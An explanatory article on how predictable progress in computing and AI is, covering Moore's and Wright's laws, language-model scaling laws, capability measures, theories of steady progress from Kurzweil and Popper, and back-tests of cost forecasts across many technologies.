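# Predictability of technological progress in computing and AI

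## What Moore's law, experience curves and AI scaling laws say

Computing has improved along regular curves for more than sixty years. The best known is Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at a steady interval. Manufacturing has an older regularity, the experience curve or Wright's law, in which unit cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Developers of language models, the AI systems that learn by predicting text, rely on scaling laws, which relate a model's prediction error to the computation used to train it.

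Companies use such curves to decide when to build a factory or how large a model to train, and some AI developers now propose using them to decide when to slow down. People disagree about how far to trust the curves for these decisions, how much anyone can change them, and whether one planner or many independent teams would change them more.

### Logarithmic scales

On an ordinary axis, equal distances stand for equal amounts: 10, 20, 30. On a logarithmic axis, equal distances stand for equal ratios: 10, 100, 1,000. A quantity that grows by the same percentage every year climbs ever more steeply on an ordinary chart. On a logarithmic one it rises by the same distance every year, which makes a straight line. In symbols, a quantity that starts at y₀ and grows at a yearly rate g reaches

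y = y₀ × (1 + g)^t

after t years. Taking logarithms gives log y = log y₀ + t × log(1 + g), the equation of a straight line in t. A steeper line means a higher percentage rate, and a bend means that the rate has changed.

Small differences in slope lead to large differences over time. A quantity that doubles every year grows 100% a year, while one that doubles every two years grows about 41% a year. After ten years, the first has grown by a factor of 1,024 and the second by a factor of 32. Logarithmic charts also make forecast errors look small. On a chart that spans six powers of ten, a forecast that is wrong by a factor of two is off by only a twentieth of the chart's height.

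A straight line on a chart with logarithmic scales on both axes represents a power law, y = a × x^b, in which each doubling of the input x changes y by the same percentage. Steady progress from year to year therefore requires the input to keep multiplying.

### Moore's law

Gordon Moore, who ran research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, explained in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965) that adding components to a chip at first makes each one cheaper. Beyond some number, defects spoil so many chips that the cost per component rises again. Moore put the number of components that minimized the cost of each one at 50 per chip for 1965. That number had roughly doubled every year, and he extended the trend to 65,000 in 1975. The trend rested on five data points from 1959 to 1964, according to *1965*, a short history of the law by the Computer History Museum. In 1975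 Moore, by then at Intel, lowered his forecast to a doubling every two years.

As a formula, Moore's law is

N = N₀ × 2^(t/T)

where N is the number of components per chip after t years, N₀ is the number at the start, and T is the doubling time: one year in the 1965 version, two in the 1975 version.

Researchers who compare technologies use the name more loosely. In Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Moore's law is the hypothesis that the unit cost of any given technology falls exponentially with time:

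cost = c₀ × e^(−m×t)

Here c₀ is the starting cost, e is the constant 2.718…, and m is the yearly rate of decline. Since time is the only variable on the right-hand side, a literal reading would make progress inexorable and independent of anything people control, such as research spending, as Nagy and colleagues point out. That is odd, because chips improve only through people's work. A more modest reading is that time stands in for the research, investment and competition that take place over the years, so the forecast holds only while they continue at their usual pace.

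### Wright's law

Theodore Wright studied the cost of building aeroplanes in 1936. The labour cost or total cost of a given design fell as a power law of the number built, as *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) recounts, and Wright's explanation was that workers on the shop floor grew familiar with the process and got better tools. The formula is

cost = a × Q^(−w)

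where Q is cumulative production, meaning every unit made so far, a is the cost of the first unit, and w is an exponent that sets how fast the cost falls. Each doubling of Q multiplies the cost by 2^(−w). Take w = 0.32, a value chosen for easy arithmetic: every doubling then cuts the cost by a fifth. If the first unit costs $100, the second costs $80, the fourth $64 and the eighth about $51. The savings get harder to come by, because each new doubling takes as many units as the whole previous history of production.

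Many writers treat "experience curve" and "Wright's law" as synonyms, but *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) uses "experience curve" for any plot of cost against cumulative production and "Wright's law" for the claim that the plot follows a power law.

Moore's law and Wright's law can both be true of the same product. Suppose cumulative production grows exponentially, so that Q = e^(g×t), with g now the growth rate of production. Substituting this into Wright's formula gives cost = a × e^(−w×g×t), which is Moore's law for cost with m = w × g. While production keeps to its trend, both laws fit past data equally well. Their predictions differ when production departs from that trend. If a subsidy doubles a factory's output, costs should fall faster under Wright's law but at the same rate as before under Moore's.

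A government weighing such a subsidy needs to know which is right, and a good fit to past data will not show this. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) notes that Wright's law can guide policy only if experience causes the fall in cost. Lower costs may also increase experience, because cheaper goods sell in larger numbers.

### Pretraining loss and the scaling law

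In pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, a language model guesses the next token (a word or piece of a word) over a very large body of text. The pretraining loss measures how badly the model guesses on text it has not seen. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over all tokens. A model that gives the right token a probability of one in four every time has a loss of ln 4, or about 1.39. Perplexity is the same quantity on another scale, e^loss. Here it equals 4, the same as for a choice among four equally likely options. If the probability rises to one in two, the loss falls to 0.69 and the perplexity to 2.

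A model that predicts text well can also compress it well, because predictable text takes fewer bits to store. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes pretraining as training a compressor and proposes comparing developers by perplexity. But *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) explains that OpenAI's published figures come from a fixed set of data drawn from its own codebase. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that companies split text into tokens differently and train on different data, which changes the scores. If one company's model has a loss of 1.39 on its code and another's has the same loss on news articles, the models may not be equally good. The measure also leaves out reinforcement learning, a later training stage that, according to *Measuring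 model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), teaches models skills such as solving science problems and writing code.

The scaling law for loss is

L = E + A × C^(−α)

L is the loss, and C is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. A scales the part of the loss that compute can reduce, and α determines how quickly that part shrinks as compute grows. E is a floor that the loss cannot go below, however much compute is used. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) interprets this floor, under certain assumptions, as the unpredictability of the data itself. For example, even a perfect reader cannot be sure whether "tea" or "coffee" comes after "She ordered a cup of".

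*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, notes that the exponent α is small in many experiments with language models, so large multiples of compute reduce loss only modestly. Suppose that α is 0.05, the floor is 1.7 and the removable part of the loss is 1.0. Ten times the compute shrinks the removable part to 0.89, and the total loss falls from 2.70 to 2.59. Halving the removable part would take about a million times the compute. The formula does not show how much a drop of 0.11 matters in practice.

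Only the removable part of the loss, L − E, forms a straight line on log-log axes. The total loss curves as it nears the floor, E, so extrapolating it with a straight line can produce badly wrong forecasts. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) fits loss against model size for six Pythia models, with and without a floor, and the two exponents differ by nearly a factor of two. The floor is hard to estimate because it has to be fitted together with the other parameters.

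A developer can use the same compute, C, to train a larger model or to train on more text, and a poor split wastes some of it. *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (2026) therefore fits the curve to the lowest loss achieved at each level of compute. The curve describes what good training achieves with the methods used, and a better method would give a different curve. "Algorithmic efficiency" is the usual name for how much capability a given amount of compute produces.

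The scaling law doesn't include time, so to forecast the loss in 2030, a forecaster must first predict how much compute someone will use by then, which depends on money, chips and electricity. Similarly, Nagy and colleagues note that using Wright's law requires a separate forecast of production. Moore's law requires only a date, but forecasters who use it must assume that whatever drove the trend will continue.

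### Two measures of capability

Most people care less about a model's loss than about its downstream performance, which is how well it does tasks such as repairing a program or answering a medical question. Researchers usually measure this with a benchmark, a fixed set of problems with a score. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) observe in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that most benchmarks saturate within months or a few years, meaning that models come close to full marks and their scores no longer distinguish between them.

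Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, joins many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Its statistical model estimates a capability for every AI model and a difficulty for every benchmark, such that

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (ECI − D)))

where D is the benchmark's difficulty and s is its slope, which sets how sharply scores rise around that difficulty. A model whose ECI equals D should score 50%. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. A rise in ECI from 140 to 150 lifts the expected score from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, and from 25% to 72% on the steeper ARC-AGI. The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI fixed them by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from 2025, at 150. The method treats capability as a single number, which Ho and colleagues readily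 admit is a simplification. A model that excels at code and struggles with images gets one score for both.

The time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI completes with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%. The evaluation organisation METR gives more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, to skilled people and to AI agents. It then fits a curve for how an agent's chance of success falls as the human time rises, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts GPT-5's 50% horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes. That figure describes the difficulty of the tasks, and GPT-5 may finish them much faster. Its chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always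 failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

When Epoch AI launched the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a 5-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon. If that relation holds, progress that forms a straight line on an ordinary chart of ECI forms an exponential curve on an ordinary chart of time horizons. Whether AI progress looks steady or explosive therefore depends partly on the choice of axis.

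### What a forecast can be about

People who disagree about the predictability of AI are often forecasting different things. Four are worth keeping apart:

- An input, such as compute. Data centres take a long time to build, and Epoch AI's *Impact Report 2025* describes following their construction through satellite images and permits, which gives early signs of how much compute is coming.
- A technical measure, such as components per chip or pretraining loss.
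- A particular capability, such as whether a model can find a security flaw in an unfamiliar program.
- An effect on society, such as a change in employment.

A good forecast of a model's loss does not automatically yield a good forecast of its capabilities, and a good forecast of capabilities does not automatically yield a good forecast of their effects on society. Loss can fall smoothly while nobody knows which skills will appear at which level. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, said that no one on Earth had predicted where each capability would appear on OpenAI's published loss curve. METR warns that an eight-hour time horizon would not mean that AI can automate all jobs, because its test tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, while most jobs involve other people, background knowledge and results that no program can score.

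In his 1965 article, Moore predicted that an integrated circuit would hold 65,000 components by 1975. He also predicted home computers, automatic controls for cars and portable communications equipment, but gave no year for any of them.

### Steering and planning

Steering means deliberately changing the speed or direction of technical progress. Subsidies, research budgets and export bans are attempts at it. A current proposal by Pachocki concerns speed. In the summary by Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, AI companies would adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements, and each would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. The scheme requires loss to be a fair guide to what a model can do, but it does not require a forecast of when a company will reach a limit.

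Steering research does not require central control of it. In centralised planning, one body chooses which technical approaches receive resources, whereas in decentralised development many independent bodies choose their own. The distinction depends on who chooses the approach, not on who funds it. If a ministry funds ten rival teams and lets each pursue its own design, the technical choice is still decentralised, while a private company that orders all its laboratories to pursue one design is planning centrally within the company.

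Most real programmes are partly planned and partly free. In the chip industry, Moore's law became a common target that engineers had to meet, according to the Computer History Museum. Later, a shared technology roadmap set out what the industry had to achieve and by when, but firms still competed over how to achieve it. Calling a programme "planned" or "free" therefore explains little without specifying which decisions a single body made and which it left to others.

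## Theories of why progress is regular, and arguments that it cannot be predicted

Individual inventions arrive at irregular, unpredictable times, and engineers spend years on ideas that fail. Yet for decades the cost of a transistor fell by roughly the same percentage each year. There are several theories of how irregular work could produce such a steady rate. The philosopher Karl Popper, however, argued that no method can predict the growth of knowledge, on which technical progress depends.

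### From Wright's law to Moore's law

In 1979 Devendra Sahal pointed out that when cumulative production grows exponentially at a rate g, Wright's law becomes Moore's law for cost, with m = w × g. If an industry's yearly output has long grown at a constant rate, its cumulative production grows at the same rate, so the industry meets this condition.

Suppose that cost falls 20% with each doubling of cumulative production, and that production doubles every two years. After two years, cost stands at 80% of its old level. After one year it stands at √0.8, or 89.4%, so the yearly fall is about 10.6%. Over ten years the figures run as follows:

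| Year | Cumulative production | Unit cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | $100 |
| 2 | 2,000 | $80 |
| 4 | 4,000 | $64 |
| 6 | 8,000 | $51 |
| 8 | 16,000 | $41 |
| 10 | 32,000 | $33 |

One forecaster plots these costs against the year, with cost on a logarithmic scale, and another plots them against cumulative production, with both axes logarithmic. Both get a straight line, and both forecast a cost of $26 in year 12 if production keeps to its trend. No statistical test on these six rows can favour either law, because production can be calculated from the year and vice versa.

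If cost falls exponentially at a rate m for reasons unrelated to production, while production happens to grow exponentially at a rate g, a plot of cost against cumulative production still gives a perfect experience curve, with w = m / g. A plot of cost against anything else that grew exponentially in those years, such as the number of airline passengers, would also give a perfect curve.

Real industries come close to this. Nagy and colleagues found that cumulative production grew roughly exponentially in almost all of 62 technologies, and that the w they measured directly was close to m / g. For transistors, the estimates of Lafond and colleagues imply that cost fell by about 39% a year while cumulative production grew by about 79%. Sahal's formula then gives w = 0.856, and a direct fit gives 0.849.

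Data can distinguish the two laws only if the growth rate of cumulative production fluctuates, and adding up past output smooths away most fluctuations. If an industry that has made 1,000 units halves its output from 100 a year to 50, its cumulative production still grows by 5% that year instead of 10%. Lafond and colleagues show that when growth is constant, forecasts from the two laws have the same expected error. They also mention work by Magee and colleagues, who measured experience by yearly patents and found that costs kept falling exponentially in fields where patenting did not grow exponentially. That counts against Wright's law, though patents are a loose substitute for units produced.

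Sahal took Wright's law as given. Why cost should follow a power law in the first place is a separate problem.

### Trial and error with linked parts

McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, derive a power law from random tinkering. Their model treats a technology as a set of parts, or steps in a process, each with its own cost. Changing one part also affects the cost of others that depend on it. An attempt at improvement goes like this:

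1. Pick a part at random.
2. Find the cluster of parts whose costs depend on it, including the part itself.
3. Draw a new random cost for every part in the cluster.
4. Keep the changes if the cluster's total cost falls. Otherwise discard them all.

If there is only one part and its possible costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the chance that an attempt finds a lower cost equals the current cost. Half of all attempts succeed when the cost is 0.5, but only one in a hundred when it is 0.01. A success cuts the cost by half on average, but each halving takes about twice as many attempts as the one before. The expected cost after t attempts is 1 / (1 + t), which is 0.1 after nine attempts and 0.01 after 99.

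Linked parts make success rarer, because a gain in one can bring a loss in another. Suppose every part has come down to a tenth of its maximum cost. A random change to a part that stands alone succeeds one time in ten. A change that also redraws the costs of two other parts succeeds about one time in 220. In the long run

cost ∝ (number of attempts)^(−1/(γ×d))

where d is the number of parts in each cluster and γ measures how hard it is to find a cheaper version of a single part. If γ × d = 1, doubling the attempts halves the cost. If γ × d = 3, doubling them cuts cost by about 20%, a figure common in studies of real industries.

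The total number of parts affects how long the decline takes to settle into a power law, but not its eventual slope. If γ = 1, a product with a thousand parts in clusters of two will eventually get 29% cheaper with each doubling of attempts, while a product with only ten parts, all of which depend on one another, will get 7% cheaper.

In most real designs, some parts have more links than others. A part can improve when engineers change it directly or when they change another part that affects it, and the easier route sets its pace. The part that is slowest to improve sets the pace of the whole product. McNerney and colleagues replace d with a measure of this bottleneck, which they call the design complexity. In their simulations of designs with seven parts, total cost fell fairly smoothly when four parts tied for slowest, because gains in the four averaged out. When one part was slower than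 all the rest, cost stayed flat for long periods and then dropped in large steps. The model therefore gives a reason why some technologies should be easier to forecast than others.

The model's assumptions are crude. In it, engineers change parts at random, though McNerney and colleagues accept that an intelligent designer should do better. Costs can fall towards zero, although real products need materials and energy. The links between parts stay fixed, whereas a redesign would change them and so alter the slope of the cost curve. No one has a good independent measure of γ, so the match with the familiar 20% is suggestive at best.

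The model also describes progress in terms of the number of attempts, so relating progress to units produced or years requires a further assumption. If each unit produced brings one attempt, the result is Wright's law. To get Moore's law, the number of attempts must grow exponentially with time, which would fit the large growth in research effort behind the steady improvement of chips.

### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

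The inventor Ray Kurzweil proposed a mechanism in which progress speeds itself up. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, argues that people use the best tools of one generation to build the next, as when engineers design new chips on computers that contain the old ones. The mathematical version has two assumptions. The power of computers per dollar, V, is proportional to W, the world's knowledge of how to build them. Knowledge, in turn, grows at a rate proportional to V. Together they give

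dW/dt = k × W

whose solution is exponential growth. Kurzweil then adds spending on computers, N, which also grows exponentially. The equation becomes dW/dt = k × N × W, and now the growth rate itself grows exponentially. (The solution printed in the essay has a slip: its exponent grows only with the square of time. Solving the equation correctly does give the "double exponential" that Kurzweil describes.)

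Knowledge has a constant doubling time only if it grows at a rate strictly proportional to its current level. If discoveries get harder to make, so that quadrupling knowledge only doubles the rate of discovery, knowledge grows as the square of time. It quadruples between year 10 and year 20, then takes until year 40 to quadruple again. Some kind of feedback surely exists in computing, but feedback alone does not produce a constant doubling time, let alone a shrinking one.

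Kurzweil's evidence for a shrinking doubling time is a chart of 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century. Calculating speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and about every year by 2001. The machines used five successive technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Each technology follows an S-curve, growing slowly at first, then quickly, then levelling off near a ceiling. Kurzweil argues that when one technology nears its ceiling, another takes over, so computing as a whole keeps growing exponentially. On this view, Moore's law is the S-curve of the integrated circuit, and its end would not end the wider trend. *The real cost of sequencing* similarly describes the long exponential trends in chips and data storage as a series of overlapping S-curves.

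Overlapping S-curves add up to a steady exponential only if each new technology arrives on time and raises the performance ceiling by a similar multiple. If each one raises the ceiling a thousandfold and a new one arrives every twenty years, performance doubles about every two years on average. If one is twenty years late, the trend has a twenty-year plateau. Kurzweil lists several possible successors to the flat silicon chip, including three-dimensional, optical and quantum computing. Having many candidates makes it more likely that one will work, but does not guarantee that one will be ready when the old technology stalls.

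Kurzweil extends the law to all of evolution and history. A second chart, with logarithmic scales on both axes, plots the time from each major event to the next against how long ago the event happened, from the first cells to the computer. The points fall near a straight line, and the time between events shrinks towards the present.

Critics reply that the pattern comes from people choosing the milestones in hindsight. Suppose someone remembers one great event from 10,000 years ago, one from 1,000, one from 100 and one from 10. The gaps between them are 9,000, 900 and 90 years, which form a perfectly straight line on such a chart. A historian in 1700 who remembered the past in the same way would have found progress accelerating towards 1700. The physicist Theodore Modis raised this possibility in 2012. An acquaintance had told him that Facebook belonged on the list because it was as important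 as the internet, and Modis wondered whether anyone would think so in a thousand years.

The milestones have other weaknesses. Kurzweil claims that 15 independent lists support his chart. *The Singularity Myth* (Modis, 2006) explains that the lists came from Modis's own articles, that two of the original lists were heavily influenced by the others, and that the fifteenth was an average of 13 of them. *The Singularity* (Washington Monthly, 2005) notes that the chart stopped about 30 years before the article was written, and extends the line. The extended line implied that world-changing inventions should by then have been about a week apart.

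Kurzweil has some support. According to *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective*, the Russian physicist Alexander Panov compiled a list without knowing of Kurzweil's, and a very similar curve fits it. Kurzweil's personal taste is therefore a poor explanation for the pattern, though a bias shared by everyone who looks back from the same date is still possible. Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, also doubts that forgetting explains the whole pattern, because the most important events should be remembered and the period since the Renaissance is too short for people to have forgotten many.

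The chart of computing speed is more reliable, since anyone can measure calculations per second per dollar. But Kurzweil chose 49 "famous" machines for it, and *Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* objects that his 2005 book shows many technologies that improved exponentially and omits those that did not. A fair test has to include technologies whether or not they improved exponentially.

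### Popper's argument against prediction

Popper's target in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) was the belief, which he attributed to Marxists among others, that science can foretell the course of history. The argument in its preface is short:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge.
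3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.

The argument depends mostly on its second step. A person who predicts a discovery in full has already made it. Anyone in 1940 who could describe an integrated circuit in enough detail to build one would have invented the integrated circuit, so it would no longer have been a future discovery.

Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that this is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means what people will know later but do not know now, then nobody knows it now. The definition cannot show how much such knowledge there will be, or that nothing important about the future is knowable. People also foresee inventions in outline. Some predicted television at the start of the twentieth century without knowing how to make one, just as Moore later predicted home computers.

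Forecasts of a rate avoid Popper's argument in a different way. Someone can forecast that the cost of a transistor will halve within two years without knowing how engineers will do it, just as an insurer can forecast the number of deaths in a city next year without knowing who will die. Popper's argument rules out foreseeing the content of an invention, but it leaves open whether anyone can forecast an aggregate rate.

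Whether rates are predictable is an empirical question. Kurzweil (2006) compares technology to a gas, in which nobody can predict the path of one molecule but the pressure of trillions follows simple laws. This comparison makes technology seem too regular, because gas molecules are alike and extremely numerous, while a single invention can matter more than thousands of others. In the model of McNerney and colleagues, averaging gives a smooth line when many parts of similar importance improve separately, but not when one bottleneck limits overall progress. Unlike molecules, chip makers could also respond to forecasts, and they treated Moore's law as a target.

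Popper's further objection does apply to rates. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he distinguished scientific laws, which hold universally, from trends, which last only as long as the conditions that produced them. He gave technical progress as an example of a trend that people mistake for a law. Astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead because the solar system is isolated and repetitive, and human society is neither. On this view, Moore's law is a trend rather than a law. Wright's law at least has the conditional form that Popper considered typical of science: if production doubles, cost will fall by a certain percentage. But that percentage comes from past data and may also change when conditions do.

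Popper adds, in a passage reproduced on the blog Farnam Street, that watching one caterpillar, however carefully, will not help anyone predict that it will turn into a butterfly. Someone who has seen other caterpillars could predict it easily. Nagy and colleagues take roughly this approach to technologies. They treat each one as a draw from a large collection and use the record of the others to estimate how far a forecast is likely to miss. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) likewise uses the record of 53 technologies to attach a margin of error to cost forecasts. The approach works to the extent that the new case resembles the old ones. There are plenty of comparisons for chips, solar panels and chemicals, but there are none for human history as a whole, and it is unclear what the right comparisons are for AI.

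### When a regularity stops

All of these theories allow the rate of progress to change, but none predicts when it will. Under Sahal's derivation, the yearly fall in cost slows when production grows more slowly. In the model of McNerney and colleagues, a new design changes the slope. Kurzweil's S-curves flatten as each technology nears its ceiling.

The data give little warning either. On the simplest S-curve, the logistic, the growth rate at any moment is

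growth rate = k × (1 − y / L)

where y is the present level, L is the ceiling and k is the growth rate at the start. At 1% of the ceiling, growth has slowed by 1%. At 10% of the ceiling it has slowed by only a tenth. In the figures of Lafond and colleagues, the yearly change in the logarithm of transistor cost typically strayed from its average by about half of that average. Against so much noise, a slowdown of a tenth would take decades to stand out. *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density* notes that S-curves are compatible with the history of chips, even though most people think of that history as exponential.

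Modis's milestones show how much a forecast can depend on the choice between an exponential and a logistic curve. The exponential put the next milestone in about 2008, 13 years after the internet, which Modis dates to 1995. A logistic fitted to the same history put it in 2033. The logistic fitted slightly better, but Modis thought the data too uncertain to take either fit seriously. Modis has since decided that the milestone was AI and that it arrived in 2023.

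Modis nevertheless holds that all natural growth is logistic, and tried to find where the ceilings lie by comparing the point at which growth begins to look explosive with the final ceiling in known cases. But Modis had shown in the same article that this point moves with the vertical scale of the chart, so it is a poor place to measure from. One of the known cases was American oil production, where the supposed ceiling depended on the methods of the time. Hydraulic fracturing later raised yearly output above its 1970 peak by reaching oil that earlier methods could not extract profitably.

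Physics can sometimes show that progress by a particular method must end. Transistors cannot shrink below the size of an atom, so Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019, though he expected computing to keep improving. Forecasting when the wider trend will end requires knowing that no new method will replace the old one, which depends on inventions nobody has made yet.

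## Back-tests of trend forecasts on many technologies

A back-test measures how far off a forecasting method would have been in the past. Researchers make forecasts using only the data available at some past date, then compare them with what happened in the following years. Repeating this for dozens of technologies gives a margin of error for the next forecast, although nobody can say in advance when a trend will end.

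### A random walk with drift

Farmer and Lafond treat the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

Here y(t) is the logarithm of cost in year t, and the drift μ is the average yearly change in y. The last term, n(t), is a random shock in year t, and its typical size K is called the volatility. A drift of −0.50 means that cost falls by about 39% in an average year, since e^(−0.50) is about 0.61.

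Fitting a straight line to past data on a logarithmic chart assumes that cost strays from the line in one year and returns to it in the next. In a random walk, by contrast, shocks last. If a shortage of materials makes solar panels 20% more expensive, every later change starts from the higher price. The two methods can therefore differ even in their forecasts for the following year. Nagy and colleagues fitted a straight line to solar electricity costs up to 2009, when expensive materials had pushed costs above the trend. Their forecast began with a sharp drop back to the line, whereas a random walk would have started from the 2009 cost. Farmer and Lafond found the random walk more accurate on average, especially at short horizons.

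To make a forecast, they start from the latest cost and continue at the average past rate. This can go wrong in two ways. First, future shocks accumulate. Each one adds K² to the variance of the error (the average squared error), so a forecast τ years ahead picks up τ × K². Second, the estimated drift is never exactly right. An average of m past changes has a variance of K²/m, and the forecast repeats the same mistake every year, which multiplies that variance by τ². Together:

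variance of the error = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The two parts are equal when the forecast covers as many years as the past data. For a 20-year forecast from five past changes, the bracket is 20 + 80 = 100, so most of the variance comes from the poorly estimated drift. With 37 past changes, the bracket is 20 + 11 = 31.

The transistor data include 37 past changes in cost, with a drift of −0.50 and a volatility of 0.24. Over ten years the logarithm of cost should fall by 5, and since e^5 is about 148, the median forecast is a 148-fold fall. The variance is 0.24² × (10 + 100/37), or 0.73, so the standard error is 0.855, equivalent to a factor of about 2.4 either way in cost. The formula thus gives roughly a two-in-three chance that cost will fall between 63-fold and 350-fold.

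### The back-test

Farmer and Lafond started with 66 cost series and kept the 53 that showed a statistically significant fall in costs. For each technology, they started from every possible past year, estimated the drift and volatility from the five most recent cost changes at that point, and forecast the cost in each later year up to 20 years ahead. This produced 6,391 forecasts.

The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as it implies. The likely reason is that shocks in neighbouring years tend to point the same way, so they cancel out less than independent shocks would. Farmer and Lafond therefore let a fraction θ of each year's shock carry over into the next year. This multiplies the variance by roughly

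(1 + θ)² / (1 + θ²)

which is about 1.9 when θ is 0.63, the value that best matched the errors. That value is open to some doubt. Direct estimates from the individual series average only about 0.25, and Farmer and Lafond chose 0.63 by looking at the very errors they wanted to explain. On the other hand, this one number produced a good match across 20 horizons, which it could easily have failed to do.

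The correction makes a practical difference. The table shows the full formula's results for transistors and for DRAM, the memory chips that hold a computer's working data.

| Ten-year forecast | Transistor | DRAM |
|---|---|---|
| Drift per year | −0.50 | −0.45 |
| Volatility | 0.24 | 0.38 |
| Median fall in cost | 148-fold | 90-fold |
| One standard error, simple formula | factor of 2.4 | factor of 3.9 |
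| One standard error, corrected | factor of 3.2 | factor of 6.2 |
| Range of two standard errors, corrected | 15-fold to 1,500-fold | 2.3-fold to 3,500-fold |

The two technologies improved at similar rates, but the forecast for DRAM is much less certain. A company could safely plan on memory being cheaper in ten years, but not on any particular price.

Among the 53 technologies, those that improved faster tended to be more volatile. The fitted line is K = 0.02 + 0.76 × (yearly rate of improvement), where K is volatility, and it accounts for 87% of the variation in volatility. DRAM lies close to the line. The transistor was unusually steady for something that improved so fast, with a volatility of 0.24 compared with 0.40 on the line. Geothermal electricity was among the slowest to improve, taking ten years for its cost to fall about as far as a transistor's did in one, and the corrected margin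 on a ten-year forecast is only about 12%. Farmer and Lafond knew of no reason to expect this relationship between improvement and volatility. They suggest that investors may be trading risk against return, or that rapid improvement may amplify fluctuations.

Some of the pattern may come from how the technologies were selected. A slow trend with large shocks is rarely statistically significant, so such technologies tend to be excluded. American corn, one of the 13 excluded series, had a drift of −0.02 and a volatility of 0.17, about five times what the line predicts for that drift.

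Selection also limits what the back-test shows about whether progress continues. Farmer and Lafond applied the significance test to each complete series, which a forecaster partway through the series could not have done. The excluded series include crude oil, petrol and nuclear electricity. The cost of nuclear electricity rose by about 14% a year, yet someone choosing promising technologies in 1960 might well have chosen it. The back-test therefore measures the size of forecast errors for technologies that did improve, but not how often promising technologies fail to improve. Farmer and Lafond got similar results when they repeated their analysis on random halves of the 53 technologies, but those halves also contained only technologies that had improved.

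The number of forecasts also overstates the evidence, since one bad year can cause errors in many overlapping forecasts. Farmer and Lafond allowed for the overlap by running the same test on simulated data, but technologies with long records still count for more. Milk production in the United States, with 79 years of data, supplies 1,270 of the 6,391 forecasts, and only nine technologies have enough data for even one 20-year forecast. About three-quarters of the technologies are chemicals or metals, and just four are computing or electronic hardware. Giving every technology equal weight did not change the overall result, but there is still little evidence on fast-moving technologies over long periods.

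Two findings bear on trend breaks. When Farmer and Lafond used more past data, up to 16 yearly changes, forecast errors shrank about as much as they would if each technology had a stable drift. If rates of progress had changed often, the older data would have helped less. The second finding is that progress was slightly slower than forecast at horizons beyond 11 years. Some of the series contain breaks, so the measured errors include their effect, but only for breaks of the size and frequency found in this sample.

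Farmer and Lafond used the method to forecast the price of solar modules, which was $0.82 per watt in 2013 and had been falling by about 10% a year. They estimated about a 5% chance that modules would cost more in 2030 than in 2013.

### Wright's law against Moore's law

A forecast might improve if it used production as well as the date. Nagy and colleagues compared six formulas on their 62 technologies. They tested Moore's law, Wright's law, a version of Wright's law lagged by a year, and a formula proposed by Goddard. Goddard's formula used annual production, on the theory that large factories make cheaper goods. The other two formulas combined these ideas.

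Wright's law forecast best. Moore's law was close behind, though the gap widened slightly at long horizons. Goddard's formula did worse at short horizons, which suggests that accumulated experience matters as well as the current scale of production. The formula that combined Wright's law with Moore's law fitted past data well, but with only a few years of data, an extra variable mostly helps a formula fit noise. Its forecasts were so erratic that Nagy and colleagues left it out of the final comparison.

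Forecast errors depended far more on the technology than on which law was used, and they grew roughly ten times faster for some technologies than for others. The price of beer was among the easiest to forecast, and almost any of the laws would have done well. Solar electricity was harder to forecast. Nagy and colleagues used Moore's law to forecast a cost of 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a typical error range of 3 to 12 cents, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents.

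Lafond and colleagues repeated the comparison on 51 technologies, using random walks for both laws. Their Wright's law forecasts used actual later production figures, which no real forecaster has, yet were only slightly more accurate. The two laws' errors were usually similar in size and direction because cumulative production grows so smoothly that it closely tracks time. For solar modules, the laws gave almost identical forecasts, assuming cumulative production kept growing by more than a third every year.

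An earlier test by Alberth, in 2008, found Wright's law vastly superior to Moore's law. It measured horizons in doublings of cumulative production instead of years, so its result is hard to compare directly with that of Lafond and colleagues. Most of their data series begin after production did, so they had to estimate how much each industry had already made, using a method they describe as largely untested. The series also come from published studies of experience curves, and researchers are more likely to publish results for products that follow such a curve. For an ordinary forecast, Moore's law is simpler and nearly as accurate.

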